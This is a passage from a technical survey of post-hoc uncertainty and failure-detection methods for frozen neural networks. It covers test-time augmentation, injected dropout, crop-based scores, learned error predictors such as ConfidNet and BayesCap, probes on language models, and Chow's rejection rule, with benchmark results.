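Disagreement measures how sensitive the network is to the chosen transformations. Suppose a blurred photograph gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in all five runs. The predicted label for such photographs is wrong about half the time, yet the disagreement is zero. The entropy of the mean, 0.86, reflects the ambiguity, but a single run gives the same entropy.

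If another photograph of hives gets a probability of 0.97 for shingles in every run, both the entropy and the disagreement are low, so neither reveals the error. Such errors are probably common when the network was trained with the same transformations. Training on mirrored images teaches a network to ignore mirroring, whether or not its prediction is right.

There is a theoretical argument that runs on altered inputs nevertheless estimate epistemic uncertainty. Wang and Ji show that a small change δ to an input has the same effect as a small change to the first layer's weights. If *W* is that layer's weight matrix, the equivalent change is

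$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{because} \qquad (W+\Delta W)\,x = W(x+\delta)$$

They argue from this that adding noise to the input can replace sampling from a distribution over weights. But Δ*W* depends on *x*, so the same alteration corresponds to a different weight change for each image. The argument also relies on their assumption of very large training sets.

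Their experiments directly tested error ranking. On four image datasets, they ordered a network's predictions by uncertainty and measured how accuracy changed as they included less certain ones, summarizing the result as a score where higher is better. Ranking by the entropy of a single run scored 0.902 on average, and ranking by the change in output under random input noise scored 0.869. The two were almost equal on CIFAR-10 (0.893 and 0.890), but entropy was well ahead on CIFAR-100 (0.863 against 0.772).

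Input noise helped more with some unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-100 network, it separated house numbers from ordinary images with an AUROC of 86.5%, compared with 53.4% for entropy. On LSUN scenes, both scored below chance, at 41.1% and 42.3%.

### Dropout injected after training

Monte Carlo dropout switches off each unit with a fixed probability (the dropout rate) in every run. It normally relies on a network that was trained with dropout. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, studied the effects of adding dropout layers to a network trained without them.

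A network that never learned to cope with missing units tolerates only a low rate before its predictions deteriorate. At a very low rate, however, the runs barely differ, and their variance is far smaller than the actual errors. Ledda and colleagues' solution is to keep the rate low and multiply the variance by a constant *C*. They worked on regression, where the network predicts a number. Let $\sigma_n^2$ be the variance of the runs on held-out example *n* and $\epsilon_n^2$ the squared error of their average. The best constant is

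$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\epsilon_n^2}{\sigma_n^2}$$

so if the squared errors are typically 100 times the variance, *C* is about 100. They then choose the dropout rate that gives the held-out answers the highest probability under a Gaussian with the scaled variance. With *C* inserted, this amounts to minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \log C + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log \sigma_n^2\Big)$$

Doubling every variance halves *C* and leaves this quantity unchanged. The criterion therefore improves when the averages are accurate and when the variances are larger where the errors are larger, regardless of the variances' overall size. An engineer who keeps the frozen network's original output can compute the errors from that output instead, and the criterion then measures only the pattern of the variances. *C* has no effect on failure detection, which depends only on the order of the scores.

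Ledda and colleagues first tested networks with a single hidden layer of 50 or 100 units on eight small tabular datasets. On average, networks with injected dropout were more accurate than networks trained with dropout. They attribute this to small networks underfitting when trained with dropout. They also tested a much larger convolutional network on crowd counting, which estimates the number of people in a surveillance image. Dropout rates of up to 50%, which had worked for the small networks, made this network's error grow exponentially, so they used rates between 0.1% and 1%. Even then, the error rose on three of five datasets.

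Calibration was also poor on crowd counting. In most cases, the stated and observed rates at which intervals contained the true value differed by more than 0.3 on average, where the largest possible difference is 0.5. Adjusting *C* further on held-out data reduced the gap considerably.

Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-In*, measured the damage in classification. They added dropout to ResNet-18 networks already trained on three sets of microscope images and averaged 30 runs per image. They compared a constant dropout rate with their own method, Rate-In, which adjusts the rate separately for each layer and each image. Rate-In estimates how much information about a layer's input survives dropout, lowers the rate if the loss exceeds a set limit and raises it otherwise. It needs no labels. Accuracy changed as follows:

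| Images | Original network | Constant, 5% | Constant, 20% | Rate-In, limit 0.05 | Rate-In, limit 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cells | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Blood cells | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

On the kidney cells, averaging runs with 5% constant dropout changed the predictions for at least 15% of all test images from right to wrong. At 20% dropout, accuracy fell below the one in eight expected from random guessing among the eight cell types. Rate-In preserved accuracy at the low limit but not at the high one, so someone still has to choose the limit.

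Zeevi and colleagues also found that Rate-In ranked errors better than constant dropout. On the kidney cells, accuracy among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.84 for Rate-In and 0.67 for constant dropout, though part of that gap comes from the difference in accuracy between the two methods. Their main comparison includes only forms of dropout, so it doesn't show that 30 runs rank errors better than the MSP of one run. Wang and Ji did compare injected dropout with a single run, and on their measure dropout averaged 0.874 and single-run entropy 0.902, again with most of the gap on CIFAR-100.

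### Comparing an image with its parts

Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialUQ*, use only output probabilities and six runs. They run the network on the whole image, on its four quadrants and on a central crop, with each crop enlarged to full size. For a chest X-ray network that gives a separate probability for each of 14 findings, let *p* be the probability of a finding on the whole image, *q* its average over the five crops and *m* the midpoint of the two. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over the findings:

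$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m) = p\log\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-m}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between *p* and *q* is 0 when they are equal and at most log 2, or 0.69. For example, if the network's probability of pneumonia is 0.9 on the whole image and averages 0.5 across the crops, the divergence is 0.10.

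On 25,596 X-rays from the NIH ChestX-ray14 collection, the divergence score from five crops had a failure AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.664 for Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs. The variance between predictions on the same five crops reached only 0.610, so the choice of summary mattered a great deal. The divergence formula reached 0.755 when applied to five copies with altered brightness, contrast or noise. Five separately trained networks did better than all of these, at 0.813.

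Mahbub and colleagues counted an image as a failure in this test if its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels, was among the worst 25%. Training had given rare findings extra weight, which inflated their probabilities. Hernia appears in only 86 of the 25,596 images, but the network's Brier score for it was 0.94, which is possible only if the average predicted probability of hernia was at least about 0.94. The test therefore partly measures where inflated probabilities are furthest from the labels.

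Entropy had an AUROC of 0.177 here, so the network's least uncertain outputs tended to be its worst. Flagging the images with the lowest entropy would have reached 0.823 with a single run, more than the crop score reached with six. But finding out that the order was reversed requires labelled examples. Mahbub and colleagues used labels to combine the crop score with entropy and two other scores, which reached 0.832, or 0.788 without entropy.

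The ImageNet experiment uses the usual definition of failure, a wrong label. On three networks, the crop score had failure AUROCs of 0.717, 0.710 and 0.641, while the MSP had 0.913, 0.923 and 0.913. Combining the scores with weights fitted to labelled images gave 0.917, 0.937 and 0.936. Removing the crop score from the combination lowered the AUROC by about 0.005 or less.

Cropping often changes an image's correct label, which may explain some of the weak results. A lung nodule in one corner of an X-ray is missing from most of the crops, so a network that classifies every crop correctly will give different predictions for the same X-ray. The crop score had an AUROC of 0.368 for nodules, worse than chance, but 0.979 for pneumonia, which is usually visible over a larger area. Using sixteen smaller crops raised the nodule AUROC to 0.589. The nodule result also depends on the network, since an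 EfficientNet-B4 reached 0.882 with the original five crops.

Mahbub and colleagues then applied the NIH network without retraining to two other X-ray collections:

| Images | Correlation of crop score with Brier score | Failure AUROC, crop score | Failure AUROC, Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.523 | 0.784 | 0.664 |
| CheXpert | 0.298 | 0.708 | 0.599 |
| VinBigData | 0.027 | 0.614 | 0.764 |

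They attribute the reversal on VinBigData to severe shift, which makes the network fail in the same way on the whole image and on its parts, so the outputs agree. They recommend Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble when the correlation falls below about 0.15. Measuring the correlation requires labelled images from the new site, because the Brier score depends on the true labels. They also classify Monte Carlo dropout as needing dropout layers during training, so a hospital whose network was trained without them could not simply switch to it.

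### Repeated sampling of language models

Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers without any change to the input or the weights. Software can ask a frozen model the same question ten times, group the answers that mean the same, and use the share that match the reported answer as a confidence score. If seven answers give 1912 as the year of an event, two give 1913 and one gives 1921, the score for 1912 is 0.7. Grouping is easy for years but hard for paragraphs, and may need a second model that makes its own mistakes. The sampling settings matter because a model that always picks the most probable word gives ten identical answers. The software can also reword the question, and Mahbub and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Khan and Fu that does this to check vision-language models for consistency. If a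 misconception is widespread in the training text, all ten answers may repeat it and produce a score of 1.

### Keeping the original output and paying for the runs

As with the Laplace approximation, only the original run should set the output if predictions must stay fixed. In the hives example, the system should report hives and use as its score either the mean probability of hives, 0.42, or the share of runs that predict hives, 3 in 5. Injected dropout should run in a separate copy of the network so that it can't affect the reported output. Unlike scores from fixed crops and rotations, dropout scores also change from one set of runs to the next, so a borderline image may raise an alarm one day and not the next unless the software fixes the random numbers.

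Computation grows in proportion to the number of runs. For the 25,596 X-rays, Mahbub and colleagues needed about 8 minutes for six runs per image (roughly 19 milliseconds per image) and about 39 minutes for 30 runs with dropout (roughly 91 milliseconds per image). Both are fast enough for a queue of scans. Rate-In also has to search for its dropout rates, which took up to 0.7 seconds per image in classification and up to 90 seconds for three-dimensional scans.

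If one run takes 20 milliseconds, six runs in sequence take 120. The label is ready after the first run, but the warning arrives 100 milliseconds later, by which time a car at 100 km/h has travelled another 2.8 metres. Running all six at once avoids the delay only if the car's computer has enough spare capacity. Doing the extra runs only on images with a low MSP would save computation, but it would skip the confident errors that the MSP already misses.

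## Training a second model to predict the first one's errors

The estimators so far use a formula fixed in advance, such as a distance or the disagreement between runs. An error predictor is a second model that learns from labelled examples where the frozen network tends to go wrong. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. Freeze the network and run it on labelled examples.
2. Give each output a target that measures how good it was. The simplest target is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong.
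3. Train the second model to predict this target from the input, the network's features, its output or a combination of these.
4. In use, run both models. Report the frozen network's output, with the second model's prediction as its confidence score.

### ConfidNet and the choice of target

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained their error predictor, ConfidNet, to estimate the true-class probability (TCP), which is the probability that the frozen classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier labels a photograph of hives as shingles with a probability of 0.97, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.97, but the TCP is at most 0.03.

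With *K* classes, the predicted label is always right if the true class probability (TCP) is above 1/2, because no other class can have a higher probability. It is always wrong if the TCP is below 1/*K*, because some other class must have a higher one. Between these values, the label may be right or wrong. With three classes, a hives photograph with probabilities of 0.40 for hives, 0.35 for shingles and 0.25 for cellulitis gets the right label at a TCP of 0.40. Another hives photograph, with 0.45 for hives and 0.55 for shingles, gets the wrong label at a TCP of 0.45. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice between the TCPs of right and wrong predictions.

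Nobody knows the true class in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate the TCP. It passes the frozen network's features through five further layers, which output a number $c$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(c(x_n) - p_{y_n}(x_n)\big)^2$$

Here $p_{y_n}(x_n)$ is the probability that the frozen network gives to the true class of example *n*. For this loss, the best possible prediction is the average TCP over all inputs that look the same to ConfidNet. If a fraction $q_k$ of those inputs belongs to class *k*, the average is

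$$c^*(x) = \sum_k q_k\,p_k(x)$$

No score can beat the MSP when the network's probabilities are exactly right, so ConfidNet can improve on it only by detecting inputs for which those probabilities are wrong. Suppose the network assigns each photograph in a group a probability of 0.97 for shingles and 0.02 for hives, but only 60% show shingles and the rest show hives. A well-trained ConfidNet would score each one at 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.59.

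A correctness head has a simpler target, 1 if the network's label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its best possible prediction is the probability that the label is right. In theory this is a better score than the true class probability (TCP), which also depends on the network's own confidence. For example, if the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for a photograph, and the first class is right 90% of the time and the second otherwise, the average TCP is 0.48. If it gives another photograph 0.99 for a class that is right only 60% of the time, the average TCP is about 0.60, so the TCP ranks the less reliable label higher.

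In Corbière and colleagues' experiments, however, the correctness target did worse than the TCP. They measured average precision for errors, which is the share of real errors among the flagged outputs, averaged over thresholds. ConfidNet scored 49.9% with the TCP and 48.0% with the correctness target on CIFAR-10, and 50.5% and 49.0% on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel. They attribute the difference to the TCP carrying more information per example. A correct label with a probability of 0.51 and one with a probability of 0.999 both have a correctness target of 1, although the first was nearly an error. The extra information matters most when there are few errors to learn from.

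A loss head predicts the network's training loss on an input. For a classifier this loss is $-\log$ of the TCP, so it ranks labelled examples in the reverse order of TCP. TCPs of 0.01 and 0.0001 are almost the same as training targets, but the corresponding losses are 4.6 and 9.2. A loss head therefore concentrates on the most confident errors, including any examples with a wrong reference label.

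Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, compared ConfidNet with the MSP over five training runs on each of five combinations of network and dataset. ConfidNet's failure AUROC was higher on all five, by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. Its AURC was lower than the MSP's by 16% for a small network on MNIST, 7% on CIFAR-10, 4% on CIFAR-100 and 1% on house numbers, where the gap was smaller than the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout had a worse failure AUROC than ConfidNet but a better AURC (0.101 against 0.108). Dropout also changes which labels the classifier gets wrong, as in Jaeger and colleagues' reproduction.

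Part of ConfidNet's gain comes from a second training stage. After fitting the added layers, Corbière and colleagues copied the classifier's earlier layers and trained the copy on the same target, leaving the original untouched. In the 2019 experiments, this raised average precision for errors on CIFAR-100 from 72.7% to 73.7%, compared with 72.0% for the MSP. The added layers alone add almost no computation, but the copy roughly doubles the total.

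### Dirichlet distributions

Some error predictors output a distribution over the class probabilities instead of one number. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. The average probability of class *k* is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. Parameters of (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give averages of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the second distribution is much narrower. A small $\alpha_0$ is meant to indicate an unfamiliar input, and an even split between classes is meant to indicate an ambiguous one.

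The Dirichlet meta-model of Shen, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, attaches small layers at several depths of the frozen network, because an unfamiliar image may look normal at one depth and odd at another. A final layer combines their results into the parameters. For an example with true class *y*, the loss is

$$\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

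The digamma function ψ is close to the logarithm for large numbers, so the first two terms are roughly the ordinary classification loss. The last term measures the distance from the flattest Dirichlet distribution and penalises confidence that the data do not support. The meta-model learns from the network's own training images. Shen and colleagues stop training when the meta-model best separates ordinary validation images from noisy copies, because stopping at the lowest classification loss gave worse uncertainty estimates.

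The gain was large on images unlike the training data. For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 86.3% with the MSP to 100.0% with the meta-model. There was hardly any gain on ordinary errors. The failure AUROC rose from 92.1% to 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 86.8% to 85.8% on CIFAR-100, although average precision for errors improved on both. Shen and colleagues tested whether the meta-model could detect mistakes in its own labels, so these error-detection results do not show how well it detects the frozen network's errors.

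The same comparison includes Whitebox, a 2019 method by Chen, Navrátil and colleagues that trains a meta-model on held-out examples to predict whether the network is right. Its AUROC for detecting failures was 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% on CIFAR-100, lower than the MSP's on both datasets. This is further evidence that a right-or-wrong target is hard to learn from a small set of errors.

Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, add far less to the network. Their module reads the last layer's features and uses them to choose one positive number *A* per input, which multiplies all the logits:

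$$\alpha_k = \log\big(1 + e^{A z_k}\big) + b_k$$

The $b_k$ are constants learned along with the module. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, with every $b_k$ equal to 1, the Dirichlet parameters add up to 9.0 when *A* = 1, and the leading class has an average probability of 0.56. When *A* = 5, they add up to 28.7 and the probability is 0.73. The module outputs a distribution over *A*, and the software averages the results for several draws from it. Performance stopped improving after about ten draws, which add little computation because the main network runs only once. Training pulls the Dirichlet parameters towards a target sharply concentrated on the true class.

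Multiplying all logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. Scaling each class's logit separately, or mixing logits across classes, often reduced accuracy.

Chun and colleagues fitted their module on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and tested it on the other 40,000. Its average precision for correct outputs was 88.0%, compared with 79.0% for a copy of the network fine-tuned on the same 10,000 images. However, fine-tuning had cut the copy's accuracy to 46.0%, while accuracy with the module was 79.6%. A random score has an average precision equal to the accuracy, so the module was 8 points above chance and the fine-tuned copy was 33 points above. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about which score ranks errors better, and it omits the original network with its own MSP.

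A more informative comparison in the same paper uses one fixed multiplier for every image. On ImageNet, the fixed multiplier was slightly better than the learned module at ranking right outputs above wrong ones by their largest probability. The learned module was clearly better at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Networks that predict images or quantities

Many frozen networks output numbers rather than labels, for example a sharpened photograph or the distance to every point in a road scene. Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues (2022), in *BayesCap*, add a second network that reads only the frozen network's output $\hat y$. For each pixel it produces a reconstruction $\tilde y$ and two parameters, α and β, which describe how far the true value *y* is likely to be from it. The loss per pixel is

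$$\lambda\,|\tilde y - \hat y|^2 + \left(\frac{|\tilde y - y|}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta} - \log\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + \log\Gamma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the frozen output. The other terms together give the negative log-probability of the true value under a generalised Gaussian distribution, in which α sets the width and β the shape. The distribution is an ordinary Gaussian at β = 2 and has heavier tails for smaller β, which suits outputs with occasional large errors. λ starts at 10 and gradually decreases during training, so BayesCap first learns to copy the output and then to predict the errors.

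BayesCap was attached to published networks for four tasks. When a network translated one type of brain MRI scan into another, the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.58. A network trained from scratch to estimate its own uncertainty reached 0.52, and estimating uncertainty from runs on altered inputs gave 0.05 to 0.16. In filling masked parts of photographs, BayesCap reached 0.68 and the network trained from scratch 0.44. The 0.68 probably overstates how well BayesCap predicts errors, because the pixels outside the mask have no error and BayesCap learned to give them almost no uncertainty. The correlation therefore partly measures whether it found the mask. The network trained from scratch was also much worse at filling the masked parts, with a mean error of 15.7% against 9.1% for the frozen network.

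An estimator that sees only the output assumes that the output contains enough of the input. This fails when two different scenes lead to the same prediction. If a depth network gives the same depth map for a clear road and a foggy one, BayesCap must give both the same uncertainty. Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, therefore feed their variance model both the input *x* and the frozen prediction *f(x)*. The loss is

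$$\frac{(f(x)-y)^2}{2\,g(x, f(x))} + \frac{1}{2}\log g(x, f(x))$$

The loss is lowest when *g* equals the frozen network's average squared error for each input and prediction. This makes *g* a direct estimate of the error, whether that error comes from noise in the data or the network's own mistakes. Training cannot alter the frozen prediction, which enters the loss as a fixed number.

Bramlage and Curio tested the model, IO-CUE, on a network that estimates depth in indoor scenes. They fitted it on about 3,000 images, a tenth of the network's training set. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.53, compared with 0.35 for BayesCap and 0.40 for an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble makes different errors from the frozen network, so its 0.40 is not strictly comparable. IO-CUE used the same architecture as the frozen network, and smaller versions did worse.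 Bramlage and Curio conclude that the added model has to be about as complex as the frozen network, which roughly doubles the computation.

### Too few errors to learn from

An accurate network makes few errors for a second model to learn from. A network that is 98% accurate on 5,000 held-out cases makes 100 errors. A correctness head that takes a weighted sum of 2,048 features has 2,049 weights, about 20 per error, so it can easily overfit those 100 cases. The engineer also needs errors to test the head, and if they keep back 50 of the 100 and the failure AUROC is 0.90, its standard error is roughly 0.03. That is about three times ConfidNet's gain over the MSP on CIFAR-10. Comparing two scores on the same 50 errors is more precise, but small gains would still be hard to confirm.

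The network's training set is larger than the held-out set, but it contains few errors for its size because training pushed the network towards the right answers. These errors are also a biased sample. Many may be images with a wrong label or no clear answer, and the network gives the correct classes higher probabilities on these images than it will on new ones. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network had an accuracy of 95.6% on its 45,000 training images and 66.0% on 5,000 held-out ones. The training set therefore contained about 2,000 errors, and the held-out set contained about 1,700 with a ninth as many images.

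Their 2019 paper fitted ConfidNet on each set in turn. The table gives average precision for errors, in percent, together with the MSP's result for the same kind of network:

| Network's task | MSP | ConfidNet fitted on training images | ConfidNet fitted on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7 | 57.3 | 33.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 35.1 | 43.9 | 34.2 |
| House numbers | 48.2 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
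| CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| CamVid road scenes | 48.5 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

ConfidNet did worse than the MSP in the first three rows when it was fitted on held-out images. MNIST is the extreme case because accuracy exceeded 97%, so a tenth of its 60,000 training images yields fewer than 180 errors. Fitting on held-out images was slightly better than fitting on the training set only on CIFAR-100, where the network makes many errors. Validated networks are usually accurate, so these results favour fitting on the training set despite its bias. A hospital that bought its network would need the supplier's training data to do this.

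Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small held-out set. The engineer splits the 5,000 cases into five parts, fits the error predictor on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every case has a score from a predictor that was not fitted on it. This uses all 100 errors for both fitting and testing, but does not increase their number.

A more ambitious version retrains the network itself to collect more errors. Five copies, each trained without a different fifth of 50,000 training examples, would together make about 1,000 errors on their held-out examples if each were 98% accurate. But these are other networks' errors, and retrained networks share only some of their errors. Judging by the overlaps reported earlier, between a fifth and a third of the new examples could mislead the predictor. The copies' features also cannot be pooled directly, because the same position in the feature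 list means different things in separately trained networks.

Synthetic errors are another source of training examples. An engineer can blur, darken or distort labelled images until the frozen network misclassifies them, then train the predictor on those failures. Corbière and colleagues suggest trying adversarial images for this purpose in future work. The predictor may, however, learn to recognise the distortion instead of the error. If every blurred image in the fitting data is an error, the predictor may flag all blurred images, including those the network labels correctly, and miss the sharp ones it gets wrong. The distorted set should therefore include mild versions that the network still labels correctly.

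### Shared blind spots

Like a distance score, an error predictor that uses only the network's features cannot distinguish inputs with the same features. In Li and colleagues' network, the features for cats and dogs overlapped. A correctness head on that network would learn that the label "cat" is usually right and would give dogs high scores too. More labelled cats would not help, and labelled dogs would help only to the extent that their features differ from those of cats.

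A second model that reads several layers of the frozen network recovers some of the information that the last layer has discarded. When Shen and colleagues replaced their meta-model with a single linear layer on the final features, the AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 100.0% to 90.6%, although the replacement was also simpler in other ways. Reading the original input gives the second model more information, since the network has not yet discarded any. Bramlage and Curio gave the variance model IO-CUE a noisy image together with the frozen network's prediction for the clean image. Its estimated uncertainty still rose with the noise, almost as much as when the prediction came from the noisy image, so it had learned to use information from the input that was not in the prediction.

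Even with its own input, the second model can pick up the same misleading cue as the first if both learn from the same images. Both might rely on a ruler that appears mostly beside one kind of lesion, for instance. It is safer to give the second model an input that the network never receives. In the skin-lesion example, an error predictor with access to the patient's temperature, which the photograph can't show, could lower its score for the label "hives" when the patient has a fever. The extra input also makes the predictor more independent of the network, which assessors may ask for in a monitor.

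Held-out cases from the same source as the training set have the same gaps. If neither contains photographs of dark skin, for example, the error predictor cannot learn that the network fails on them. A few hundred labelled cases from the place where the network is used may improve the error predictor more than thousands from the original source, especially since the network probably makes more errors on the new cases.

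### Scores outside the fitting data

Error predictors learn from examples, so their scores are unconstrained on inputs unlike those they were trained on. When Corbière and colleagues applied ConfidNet to road scenes from a new domain in 2020, they expected its estimates to become much worse. They therefore trained it against a discriminator, a network that tries to tell from a map of confidence scores which domain an image came from. ConfidNet learns to make maps from the two domains indistinguishable, which requires unlabelled images from the new domain. They used the scores to select reliable labels for further training. The method has a drawback for detecting errors, because if the network makes more errors in the new domain, confidence there should be lower, and matching the maps works against that.

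BayesCap did well in its own paper's test on unfamiliar inputs. On a depth network trained on German streets, BayesCap's average uncertainty separated images of German streets from images of Indian streets and general scenes with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a distance in the network's features. Bramlage and Curio set a harder test by flipping indoor images horizontally, which left colours and textures unchanged but increased the depth network's error. The ensemble distinguished flipped images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.97, while IO-CUE reached 0.79 and BayesCap 0.70. On street scenes, which have little in common with the indoor training images, both post-hoc models did only slightly better than on flipped images and stayed far below the ensemble.

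Adding blurred and recoloured images to the fitting data markedly improved both post-hoc models on flipped images and street scenes, although neither test involved blur or colour changes. In a separate experiment with flipped images in the fitting data, IO-CUE's AUROC on street scenes rose from 0.6 to 0.99. This is encouraging because the street scenes were new to the model, but the result concerns outlier detection, not failure detection.

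Bramlage and Curio also tested whether IO-CUE had learned to recognize when the network predicts poorly or only when an image is unusual. They trained four depth networks, each with a different kind of altered image in its training data, and applied an IO-CUE model trained only on unaltered images to all four. The AUROC was lowest when a network was tested on the alteration it had been trained on and could handle, and it tended to rise with the network's error across all combinations. This suggests that IO-CUE responds at least partly to the quality of the prediction, and that the cues it uses carry over between networks with the same architecture.

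The Dirichlet meta-model's results are less stable. Shen and colleagues reported near-perfect detection of house numbers even with a tenth of the fitting data. Chun and colleagues ran the same method on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 fitting images. Using the score that worked best for Shen and colleagues, they measured an average precision of 75.4% on the same task, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, compared with 73.3% for the MSP of a fine-tuned network. On ImageNet, with 10,000 fitting images, the meta-model's own labels were only 2.5% accurate, which Chun and colleagues attribute to its many parameters. A system that kept the frozen network's labels would not lose accuracy, but a meta-model that has learned so little could hardly give useful uncertainty scores for them.

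*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) extends ConfidNet's approach to jointly detect errors and out-of-distribution inputs. The second model learns a different target, computed from an evidential network, which is trained from the start to output Dirichlet parameters. The method therefore can't be applied to an ordinary classifier that is already frozen.

### Probes on language models

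A probe is a small model that reads the hidden state of a frozen language model, the list of numbers computed at each word from which the model predicts the next one. To build an error probe, an engineer collects the model's answers to questions with known solutions, records the hidden state *h* at the end of each question or answer, and fits

$$p(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Errors are just as scarce here. The language model Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe that reads one has 4,097 weights, including the bias. OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has 500 validation questions. A model that answers 88% of them correctly leaves only 60 errors to train the probe on. For free-form answers, someone also has to judge whether each answer is right, and that judge can be wrong.

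The Evidential Transformation Network is a probe in this sense, although it uses the hidden state only to rescale the model's own scores. Chun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on OBQA and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, then fitted the module on the validation questions, with the model's output restricted to the four answer letters. The module's average precision for correct answers was 97.6% on RACE and 97.2% on OBQA, compared with 97.1% and 96.9% for a further fine-tuned copy. Monte Carlo dropout did as well as the module on OBQA. Only about 56 of the 500 OBQA test questions were answered wrongly, so differences of a few tenths of a point there mean little. The Dirichlet meta-model, which reads the hidden states of all layers, scored below the fine-tuned copy on both sets.

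A probe fitted on one subject may learn features that predict errors only in that subject. For instance, a probe fitted on reading-comprehension questions might learn to associate long passages with wrong answers, but mathematics questions have no passage. To measure transfer, an engineer would fit the probe on some subjects, compute its AUROC for predicting failures within a held-out subject, and compare that with the AUROC of the model's own answer probabilities on the same subject.

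Chun and colleagues also tested whether the module's confidence separated the familiar questions from unfamiliar ones when the two were mixed. The unfamiliar questions covered mathematics, computer science and health and came from MMLU, a broad examination benchmark. The module fitted on OBQA had an average precision of 91.7%, compared with 89.8% for the fine-tuned copy, and the one fitted on RACE had 96.8%, compared with 96.0%. Like other tests of outlier detection, this one doesn't show whether the module ranks right answers above wrong ones within a new subject.

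## The case that the network's own output scores are enough

ConfidNet performed only slightly better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on most datasets, and several more demanding additions ranked errors worse than the MSP did. These results support the view that a frozen network's own outputs are enough for failure detection. The MSP requires no training data, extra runs or access to the network's internals, and it does not change the predicted label. A broader version of this position also includes other scores computed from the logits, such as the gap between the two largest. All of these scores use only the network's outputs, which makes them the least intrusive kind of addition.

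### Chow's rule

The theoretical argument rests on a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Suppose that accepting a wrong label costs 1 and flagging an input costs *c*, a number between 0 and 1. If the label is right with probability *p*, accepting it costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should flag the input whenever

$$1 - p > c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < 1 - c$$

If a missed error is as bad as 20 referrals to a clinician, *c* is 0.05 and the system should accept only labels with *p* above 0.95. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states this rule for any number of classes, where *p* is the true probability of the most likely class. If the network's output probabilities are exact, *p* is the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

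The MSP is then also the best score when nobody has specified how serious an error is. If a system accepts a label with a 0.7 probability of being right and flags one with a probability of 0.9, swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of accepted errors by 0.2. Accepting labels from highest *p* to lowest leaves no such swap to make, so it gives the lowest selective risk at every coverage. Heng and Soh (2025) prove the same result in *Know When to Abstain* using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about statistical tests. Any score that rises with *p* does equally well because it puts the labels in the same order.

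If some errors are worse than others, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is no longer the right score. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that the best system reports the label with the lowest expected loss and flags the input if that loss exceeds the loss assigned to flagging. Suppose that calling cellulitis "hives" has a loss of 5 and every other mistake has a loss of 1. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.90 for hives and 0.10 for cellulitis, the label "hives" has an expected loss of 0.5. For one with 0.80 for hives and 0.20 for shingles, the same label has an expected loss of only 0.2, despite the lower MSP. Computing the expected loss still requires nothing from the network except its output probabilities.

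All of this assumes that the probabilities are right for each input. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a study of networks that answer questions about video with sound, distinguishes this from the weaker property of being right on average. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.90 to its label for each of 200 photographs. It labels all 100 of the sharp ones correctly, but only 80 of the 100 blurred ones. The network is perfectly calibrated on average, but the MSP cannot separate the two groups. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that Chow's argument applies.

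### Rescaling the logits

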